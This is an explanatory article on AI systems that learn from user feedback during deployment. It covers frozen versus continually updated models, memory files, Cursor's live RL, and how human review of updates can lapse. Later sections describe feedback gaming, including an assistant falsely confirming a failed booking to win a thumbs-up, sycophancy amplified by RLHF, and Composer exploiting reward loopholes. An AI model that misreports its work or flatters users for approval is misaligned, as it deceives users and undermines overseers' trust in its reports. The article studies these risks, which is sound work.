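# Learning from human feedback in real time, and when AI systems may act without human review

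## Frozen models, models that keep learning, and human review

An AI system learns from human feedback in real time when it changes its behaviour within seconds to hours because of how people react to it while they use it. With most AI systems, a company has trained, tested and released a model, which then stayed the same until the company released another. Some systems now change more often. Chatbots keep notes about the people who talk to them, and coding assistants write instructions for their own later use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shipped new versions of its models several times a day, each trained on what users did with the one before.

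People have also started to let AI agents (systems that don't only answer questions but also edit files, run commands or send messages) work for long periods without anyone approving each step. They rely on evidence that the system is safe to leave alone, such as tests it passed or a record of past actions that turned out fine. If the system keeps changing, that evidence comes from an earlier version. How much this matters depends on what changes and where the system stores the change.

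### Weights, policy and reward

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with input text to give a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights. The first stage, pre-training, makes the model better at predicting text from a huge collection of documents. The pre-trained model can continue a document in almost any style, but it isn't yet a good assistant.

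OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company behind ChatGPT gets from there to a product. Staff first train the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of signals rates them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

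The policy is the rule, held in the model's weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. Training gives each action a number, called the reward, and changes the weights to increase it. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the policy is a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward is positive if the programmer accepts the suggestion, negative if the programmer rejects it, and zero if the model shows nothing.

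Suppose an agent told to free some disk space deletes old log files immediately seven times in ten and asks first the other three. Training gives a reward of −1 for deleting immediately and +1 for asking first. After a few updates, the agent deletes immediately four times in ten and asks first the other six. Training has changed the probability of each action without adding a rule about log files. Because the same weights produce everything else the agent does, its other behaviour may have changed too. For example, it may now ask permission more often before trivial steps.

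The reward has to come from somewhere. For a maths problem a program can check the answer. For advice, or tone, there is only people's judgement, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to turn that judgement into a number. People look at two replies and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits their choices, usually through this formula:

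P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If reply A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The language model then trains on these scores, which a computer can produce by the million. In the classic version, paid raters make the judgements before release, and the reward model estimates how they would have judged replies they never saw. Learning during use replaces or supplements the raters' judgements with users' actions, such as clicking a thumbs-up, keeping an edit or sending an irritated follow-up.

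### Train, freeze, test, release

Developers usually freeze a model after training, which means that its weights do not change until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) treats this step as central to safety testing. Because training and use happen at separate times, people use the same model that testers examined, and the test results hold until the next release.

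OpenAI runs each candidate model through standard question sets on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talk to it and report how it feels to use. Safety tests, which mostly cover direct harm that a malicious user could do, can block the release. For its most capable models, the company also checks whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company attack it to find weaknesses. Finally, OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and usage with those for the current model. People consider these human reactions when they decide whether to release the candidate.

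OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. Most other providers similarly release a new named model every few months, according to Jackson and colleagues. Their own suggestion model got a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every one and a half to two hours.

### Three places to keep a change

Continual learning is lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) makes "lasting" more precise by distinguishing three levels, according to where the system keeps the change.

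| Where the change sits | What carries it | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Earlier turns, held in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
| An external store | Notes, files or documents that the system can write and read later | Across sessions, until someone or something edits it | Correct or delete the entry |
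| The weights | The numbers themselves | Across sessions, until later training overwrites it | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything else learned since |

A system can use all three at once. *Position* (2026) proposes that future agents should learn in stages, with experience first entering a working memory, then collecting in a long-term memory, and only gradually reaching the weights through infrequent updates.

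The three levels fit into one small piece of mathematics. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the system an internal state *z*, which can include past messages, stored memories and the weights. When an input *x* arrives, the system draws its output *y* from a probability distribution that depends on both:

y ~ p( · | z, x)

The environment then responds with some feedback *r*, perhaps a correction or an error message, and the state moves on. Writing *U* for the update mechanism, the new state is

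z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

In a frozen system, *z* keeps its initial value through every turn of every session, so the output depends on the input alone. We can connect this with the table by splitting the state into three parts, z = (c, m, θ), where *c* is the conversation, *m* is the memory store and θ is the weights. Learning within a conversation changes only *c*, which is reset when a new session starts. Learning through a store changes *m*, and learning in the weights changes θ.

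A practical test is to ask the system the same question in fresh sessions before and after a period of use, and compare the answers. The comparison needs many samples because the output is random. If the system refused a request in 90 of 100 attempts in March and 60 of 100 in April, the difference is probably due to a change in *m* or θ rather than chance.

A "frozen system" is stricter than a frozen model. An ordinary chatbot with fixed weights is a frozen model but not a frozen system, because its fifth reply depends on the four before it. If it has a memory, it also changes between sessions. When a seller tells a buyer that "the model doesn't learn from your conversations", the statement covers only θ, so *m* may still change.

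The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a narrower definition. It reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and counts memory and document retrieval as looking things up, because someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from the weights. That difference matters a good deal for how dangerous an update is. But the wider definition is more useful for deciding whether an agent may act without review, since that requires knowing first whether its behaviour has changed at all, and a line in a memory file can change it as surely as a training run can. The wider definition also fits the EU AI Act, whose description of adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use does not mention weights.

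### Hard cases

A chatbot that remembers a user's name is doing a limited form of continual learning. Its weights don't change, but the name is added to its stored memories, and it greets the user differently the next week. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives a name as a typical thing for a user to ask ChatGPT to remember. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate remembered facts of this kind from a system's general abilities and tendencies, because a fact matters only in particular situations. Remembering a name is also not learning from feedback, because the user supplied a fact and didn't react to anything the chatbot had done.

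ChatGPT's memory can also learn from feedback in real time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists an instruction to stop bringing up a certain person among the preferences that memory should respect. That instruction is a complaint about earlier replies, and it changes later ones. This learning can happen without the user asking for it, because since April 2025 a background process has gone through past chats and created memories automatically.

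An agent that edits its own instruction file is a clearer case. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People write CLAUDE.md files, while Claude writes "auto memory" files from the corrections and preferences it encounters while working. Auto memory is on by default, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index load at the start of every session on that project. If a developer tells Claude on Monday that the team uses a different package manager, Claude can behave differently on Tuesday with the same weights. This is real-time learning from feedback by any reasonable definition. If the developer adds the same line to CLAUDE.md by hand, the behaviour may change just as much, but a person has configured the system and it has learned nothing. The case where the developer dictates the line and Claude writes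 it is hard to classify, but the classification matters little.

Whether a model that a company retrains every night is learning from feedback in real time depends on the data. If the training uses that day's reactions from users, this is continual learning in the weights, and the delay of less than a day or so puts it at the slow end of real time. If the training uses the day's news articles, the model changes just as often but learns nothing from feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues already apply "real time" to a loop measured in hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, where they can update the weights of Cursor's coding agent, Composer, from user reactions as often as every five hours.

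A model that is replaced by a new release every six months does not count as one that keeps learning, even when the training data comes from users. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left a certain setting on. A remark typed in January could therefore affect the weights of a model released in July. But people decided to train and release that model, and the weights of the model already in use stayed fixed in the meantime. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions because they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation.

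There is no sharp line between frequent releases and continual learning. As a company shortens the gap between releases from six months to a month, then a week, then a night, it has less time to test each update, and at some point a person no longer decides on each one. Whatever the vendor calls the process, it is worth asking who approves each update and how long it is tested.

### Two things a person can review

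People usually think of human review as review of actions, in which someone checks a particular action before or after it takes effect. Review of updates is a check on a change to the system before that change reaches users. OpenAI's round of tests before a release is a review of updates. So is the set of automated tests that Jackson and colleagues run on each new Composer checkpoint before they deploy it, although software does most of that checking.

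People can review a system's actions without reviewing updates to its model, and vice versa. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and none of its suggestions enters anyone's code until a programmer accepts it. But the programmer has no say in the next checkpoint, which may arrive within hours. Acceptances are also training data, so a programmer who carelessly accepts bad suggestions helps make them more common. In the opposite arrangement, a company carefully tests every new version of an agent, then lets it run all night unsupervised.

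Reviewing an agent's actions and reviewing updates to its model catch different problems, so neither can replace the other. A person who reviews actions one at a time can miss a change in how often the agent does something. If it used to ask before deleting files in nine cases out of ten and now asks in seven, each deletion still looks like the sort of thing it has always done. A person who reviews updates sees only what the tests measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their worst impulses. The update's test results had looked good, but none of the release tests measured that behavior.

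Memory files make it hard to separate review of an agent's actions from review of its updates. When an agent writes a note to itself, a person approving each action might see the write, but it looks harmless because it doesn't delete or send anything. Its effect comes in later sessions, when the note shapes actions that the reviewer may no longer be checking. Anthropic keeps these notes in plain text that anyone with access can read, correct or delete. That is an advantage over weights, but reading a note days after it took effect doesn't amount to reviewing the update. Claude Code has a stricter option for the instruction file, an interactive set-up that shows the user a proposal to review before it writes anything. Teams that share the file through version control can also inspect changes to it as they would with code.

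Reviewing updates to a model's weights takes a lot of work, for reasons that have little to do with computing. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a released model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and perhaps an outside body's sign-off, all for one exact set of weights. If the weights change, someone has to decide which of those documents still apply.

Suppose a manager checks 300 of an agent's actions, finds no mistakes and stops checking. An update then changes the agent's weights. The 300 good actions are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, and the manager can't tell from those actions whether it did. Someone who reviewed the update might know. If nobody reviewed it, the agent is working unsupervised based only on checks of the previous version.

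## How a system learns from people while they use it

A system that learns from people during use must turn their reactions into changes in its behaviour. Every method for doing this assumes something about what a reaction means, and the same reaction can change behaviour in opposite directions under different assumptions. Researchers already faced this problem when they were using two keyboard keys to train simple game-playing programs.

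### TAMER and COACH

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER. A person watches an agent act, and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent builds a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer sends a signal *h*, the program works out how wrong the prediction was,

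error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts the model to make the error smaller. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards far into the future, because an early move may only pay off at the end of a game. TAMER looks no further than the next signal. It relies on the trainer to have thought about the long-term consequences before pressing the key.

People need at least 0.2 seconds to react. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, because the agent places less than one piece a second and it is clear which placement the trainer means. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, where the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. They spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses evenly over the two or three actions the car had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

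Nine people trained Tetris agents by giving them feedback, and the agents learned much faster than they did with automatic methods. After two practice runs, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game. The best automatic methods had learned nothing after 500 games, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

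TAMER treats a signal as a rating of the action itself, so the same action in the same situation should always get roughly the same signal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a goal quickly without walking over certain squares. In the first two rounds, some dogs behaved badly, some took a safe but slow route, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe, slow route, and participants rated the change in the dog's behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking the slow route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

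MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Q* is the value of taking action *a* and then behaving as usual, and *V* is the average value of what the agent currently does. The action's advantage is *Q* − *V*. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10 points. The middle route has an advantage of about +6 if the agent nearly always takes the worst route, but about −4 once it nearly always takes the best one. Praise for the best route fades towards zero as the agent adopts it, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

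Their method, COACH, uses the trainer's signal directly to make the latest actions more or less likely, without first fitting a model of the trainer. A small wheeled robot showed how this differs from TAMER. With TAMER, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, but when the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off. TAMER had treated the smaller total as a lower rating and cut its estimate for staying below its estimate for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, although the only trainer was one of the researchers.

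Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether people rate actions by reward, by advantage or by agreement with the desired policy. They proved that a modified version converges for all three. Thumbs-up clicks are also ambiguous feedback. If a company gets fewer of them after an update, the model may have got worse, or its users may have come to expect more.

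### The Tab reward

Programmers who use Tab, Cursor's suggestion model, don't set out to train anything. They press a key to accept a suggestion, or they reject it. Jackson and colleagues explain how to turn that choice into a reward with a simplified example, in which they want Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

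0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Below that, Tab does better by showing nothing. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.)

The same trick works for any threshold *t*. Reward acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t, and the expected reward is p − t. More generally, if an accepted suggestion earns *a* and a rejected one costs *b*, showing it pays when

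p > b / (a + b)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give a threshold of 25%. The threshold is 50% if an unwanted suggestion does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much harm.

Tab never has to output *p*. Cursor trains the suggestion model directly, whereas an older approach used a separate filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, scored each situation with a small model using 11 features, such as the programming language and the last characters before the cursor, and showed nothing if the score was under 15%. Such a filter can hide a bad suggestion, but it doesn't stop the suggestion model from producing more.

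### Why the data must be fresh

Training has to find weights that earn a higher average reward, *J*. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move them:

∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is what Tab does, *r* is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current weights give to that action. E is an average over many cases, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of *a* fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative one the opposite way, and a bigger reward moves them further. COACH uses the same rule, with the trainer's signal in place of *r*.

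Suppose a single number determines, through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the probability *q* that Tab shows a particular suggestion. The slope of the average reward with respect to that number is *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − *t*), where *p* is the chance that the user accepts the suggestion and *t* is the threshold. With *q* = 0.5, *t* = 25% and *p* = 40%, the slope is 0.25 × 0.15 = +0.0375, so training makes the suggestion more common. If *p* is 10% instead, the slope is −0.0375, and training makes the suggestion rarer.

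The average in the formula covers actions that the *current* policy takes. If one checkpoint offers to rename a variable in 80% of cases and to add a comment in 20%, and an update reverses those shares, most of the old logs cover renaming, which the new checkpoint offers in only 20% of cases. Engineers can correct for this by counting each logged comment four times and each logged renaming a quarter of a time. But the estimate gets noisy when it depends on a few heavily weighted examples, and reweighting can't help with suggestions that the old checkpoint never made.

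So Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users to find out how to improve it. Releasing a checkpoint of Tab and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jackson and colleagues would like to make that much shorter. Such systems change so often because each release supplies the data for the next round of training. Testing a checkpoint before release therefore delays the learning. A company that wants a week of safety tests for each update would have to give up this method or learn from old data.

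The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer suggestions that users would reject. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

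Live training may not be necessary for a gain like this. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub improved a similar product through separate releases in April, May and November. GitHub used a large reasoning model to grade suggestions during training, then tested the best candidate models on a small share of real requests. Compared with the model then in use, the November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The two companies started from different models, so the figures don't show which method is better. GitHub's method was slow, though. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer and found none good enough to replace the May model.

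### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code, so users can't judge its work with a single key press. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a training cycle that starts with software in the editor recording how users respond to the current version of the model. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and converts them into reward signals. The training system then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. If automated tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version about five hours after the cycle began.

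The speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning it comes from the same model that the update will change. Even then, the signal is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and replies came 10.3% faster. The improvements are modest, and Cursor published them without the underlying rates or the number of users. The first two results also measure much the same user reactions that Composer trains on. Since that training led Composer to exploit some loopholes in its reward, an independent check of code quality would be better evidence.

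### Learning from a complaint

People often tell a system what was wrong with its answer during a conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in the conversation. Another 26.5% tried the same request again and included some feedback on the failed attempt, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

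Their method, RLHI, makes use of those complaints by giving the model its original answer along with the user's reply and asking it to write a better one. The result is a pair of answers to the same request, with the rewrite marked as the better. Training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. It uses the same logistic formula as a reward model, except that an answer's score is

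r = β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets how strongly the preference counts. No separate reward model is needed for this step. For requests without a complaint, the researchers generate 64 candidate answers, rank them with a reward model that has a summary of that user's preferences, and train on the best and the worst.

The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers rewritten using users' complaints, and an AI judge compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after. A control model, trained on answers rewritten without the complaints, won 46.3%. So 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained came from the extra training in general, and only about 6 came from the complaints.

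Filtering out poor rewrites mattered more. In the same kind of evaluation, the method gained 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. Users contradict themselves, ask for harmful things, and complain about correct answers. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old conversations and left the live version for future work, so RLHI shows what the messages contain but is not real-time learning.

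Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They keep the original answer and ask how likely the same model would have been to write each piece of it if it had already seen the user's next message. For piece *i* of answer *y*, with conversation *x* and follow-up *o*, the training signal is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

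where y_<i is the part of the answer before piece *i*. In their example, a user wants to know whether water is wet and asks for a yes or no. The model answers yes and adds a needless explanation, and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of the word "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9. Its signal is log 1.5, or about +0.4, and training strengthens it. If the probability of the comma that follows drops from 0.5 to 0.05, its signal is about −2.3. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

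The formula allows an update after every user message, but for their main benchmark results Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 logged conversations that other models had produced. Most scores rose slightly. One model with 4 billion weights rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a test of general helpfulness but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts.

### Changing the weights or keeping notes

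A system can also deal with a complaint by saving a note in memory and retrieving it when a similar request comes up. Feedback can also affect which notes the system retrieves. The method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores each follow-up message, with words such as "redo" counting against the previous reply and "thanks" counting for it, then uses the score to adjust a user profile that influences retrieval.

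*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares using notes with changing the model's weights live. In this system, people use an agent on their own computers while the model runs on a server. A second model reads each user reaction and votes on whether the agent's last step was good, bad or neither. If the reaction also explains what to do, as in "you should have checked the file first", the second model turns it into a hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples, and the agent stays available in the meantime.

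The test had three users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions it took before the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row. When all three users shared one model, changing the weights took 10.3 sessions on average, while two memory systems took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the averages were 15.0 sessions for changing the weights and 15.1 for each memory system.

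The researchers suggest that sharing helped because the three goals are related, but a simpler explanation may be that three people produce training data faster than one. With separate models, weight updates and memory tied overall, but results differed widely between users. The student needed 19.2 sessions with weight updates and 13.4 with whichever memory system worked better for that user, while the teaching assistant needed 11.8 and 14.8. On this evidence, a company that wants an assistant to fit one person has little reason to prefer weight updates, especially as people can read and delete notes. Weight updates do avoid filling the context window with notes.

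The two approaches can also work in sequence. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues first extract general lessons from a model's interactions with users, then train those lessons into the weights. Research from late 2026 still treats learning from ordinary use as something most systems lack. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (November 2026) describes agents that recommend products or media. They can respond to a user within an interaction, but they don't systematically make lasting improvements from the experience. The paper proposes converting new interactions into a more reusable form of training data as they come in, and repeatedly updating the recommender with it.

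### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's key press | Approval of a very recent action | Whether it rates the action or the improvement | 0.2 to 0.8 seconds |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on a whole reply | Which part was good or bad, and what everyone else thought | Seconds to minutes, if the user bothers |
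| Accepting a suggestion | It looked worth having | Whether it was correct | Usually seconds |
| An edit staying in the code | It survived later work | Whether anyone checked it | Hours or longer |
| A correction | What the user wanted instead | Whether the lesson applies to other tasks | The next message |
| Repeating a request | The first answer failed | Why it failed | The next message |
| Silence | Very little | Whether the user was satisfied, distracted or gone | Only after a wait |

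A command to stop is also feedback, and it arrives while the agent is still working. The quickest signals mostly reflect first impressions. A programmer can accept a suggestion in a second and find the bug a week later. If the system produces a new checkpoint every two hours, it will have produced 84 by then, and the acceptance may have helped train the first of them. A system with a short training cycle has to rely on signals that arrive within the cycle, unless its developers add later signals afterward.

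Silence is the hardest response to interpret, and the methods treat it in incompatible ways. TAMER makes no update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be content with the result. COACH doesn't change the policy either, but another version of the COACH paper, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, interprets zero feedback in a way that protects against forgetting. If praise marks an improvement, an agent that already does the right thing should get none. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* treats a user who carries on without correcting anything as fairly satisfied. Kleine Buening and colleagues drop conversations that have no follow-up, which removed about 6,000 of the 20,000 in their dataset. None of these systems would count someone as mildly unhappy for giving up on a useless answer and closing the window.

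### Real users and simulated ones

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by training with simulated users. Coding models already learn mainly in simulated environments, which work well because computers are easy to simulate. Jackson and colleagues argue that people are much harder to simulate, and that any model of the user introduces errors into the training. Training with real users removes this source of error.

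GitHub also had trouble with training data that only resembled real use. It first trained its edit model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse in practice than an ordinary language model. Pull requests don't include the abandoned attempts and half-written lines that make up most of editing. GitHub had to record volunteers at work to get a model good enough to release.

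The experiment by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation, since a language model played all three users. The researchers decided in advance that the simulated student would object to bold text and numbered lists, and that the teaching assistant would object to any grading under 100 tokens. Real users want things that nobody thought to put in a simulation, and they change their minds. They also know things about their own work that the developer doesn't, such as whether a piece of code fits the rest of the project. Variety among users also helps. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 people than with the same amount of data from 10.

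One large advantage of simulations is that developers can rerun them. Wang and colleagues gave their general-purpose agents eight attempts at each task in hosted environments, so that they could compare the attempts during training. A real customer asks once, sees one answer and moves on. In *Learning on the job*, Feng (2026) says that learning from real users replaces the problem of simulation with a harder one, which is extracting useful updates from interactions that nobody can replay. Mistakes also matter more with real users, because a bad answer in a simulation harms nobody.

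It isn't clear how much the realism helps. Cursor's published A/B results don't include the comparison that would settle this, which is with a version of Composer that got the same amount of extra training with simulated users. The answer may also change as agents take on longer jobs. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to leave an agent working in the background and return every few hours or less often. Each reaction would then be a clearer judgement of a finished piece of work, but there would be fewer reactions, and the agent would have taken many more actions before getting any.

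## When a system learns to win approval instead of serving the user

A customer asks an assistant to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error, but the assistant replies that the booking went through, and the customer, who can't see the error, clicks thumbs-up. If the company trains on that click, the assistant will report more bookings that never happened. This is feedback gaming, which means getting good feedback without doing what the person wanted.

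The term "feedback gaming" comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Earlier researchers had written about "feedback tampering", but Williams and colleagues wanted a term for systems that exploit flaws in how people give feedback without changing what those people value. A system can game feedback without intending to deceive, because training makes rewarded replies more common regardless of what earned the reward.

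An honest error can look identical to the customer. If the tool had wrongly reported success, the assistant would have repeated a false statement, but not because it had learned to do so from approval. One way to tell the two apart is to give the assistant the same failed booking before and after it trains on feedback. If false confirmations become more common, the feedback is probably responsible.

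A system can please people without gaming their approval. If a novelist asks for encouragement, gets it and clicks thumbs-up, the assistant has done its job. The assistant is gaming approval if the novelist asks whether the book is ready to send to publishers and it praises the book because praise earns clicks. A gambler who asks a chatbot to say that one more bet is fine is a harder case, because the gambler gets what they asked for. Calling this gaming requires a judgment about what the gambler would want after some thought, and a developer could misuse such judgments to dismiss any popular behaviour it dislikes. A reasonable test is whether people would take back their approval if they saw everything the system had done and what came of it. The airline customer certainly would, and so would many gamblers. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's warmth while knowing it is only a manner would still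 approve.

### Approval, benefit and reward

The argument that learning from users leads to gaming has three premises. First, training rewards what people visibly approve of. Second, people sometimes approve of replies that don't serve them, or disapprove of replies that do. Third, training makes the approved replies more common even in those cases.

Products differ a lot in how closely the reward follows user approval. OpenAI combines signals of whether users like an answer with signals of whether it is correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules. Cursor looks at what programmers do with the code. Approval is usually only one part of the reward, so the risk depends on how much weight it has and whether the other parts counteract it.

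There is good evidence that people can approve of AI responses that don't benefit them, especially sycophantic ones, which flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher than the others did, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

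Some of them may have been in the right, since nobody heard the other side. But another 804 people read about disputes in which an online community had judged the person to be at fault, and the effects were larger, at 62% and 28%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total in the version they published in *Science* under the same title.

The same thing happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for ones that could leave a person with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so this doesn't prove that they preferred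 the harmful one. Still, if the problem had been obvious and unpleasant to them, their ratings should have been lower. (A few users also reward bad behaviour on purpose.)

### When training increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training on such rewards makes a model more sycophantic. Standard training raises the reward but penalises movement away from the starting model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the reward and β sets how hard the training pushes. It follows that

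new odds of flattery = old odds × (average e^(βr) of flattering replies) / (average e^(βr) of other replies)

Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies (odds of 1 to 4), and every flattering reply earns one point more than the alternatives. Training with β = 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72, so the model then flatters in 40% of replies. With β = 2, it flatters in 65%. If flattery earned one point less than the alternatives, training with β = 1 would cut it to 8%.

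If the company trains again from the new version, the odds multiply again. With β = 1 and the same one-point gap, a model that flattered in one of every thousand replies would flatter in more than half after seven rounds. Each real update may change the odds much less, but Cursor can make several a day.

Training encourages flattery only when flattery earns a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues measured how often it does on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. However, a model fully trained on human preferences was more sycophantic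 overall than the version before that training.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They didn't test this. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a worse source of reward than a panel of paid raters, because the person who clicks it nearly always asked the question.

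Paid raters have the bias too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

There is also evidence that human preferences don't cause most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using checkpoints the developers had published from each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

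This is a good reason to doubt that approval creates sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about live feedback, because these models trained on fixed sets of preferences. If a model is already sycophantic before anyone uses it, the formula above multiplies a larger starting amount of sycophancy.

### Hearts at Meta

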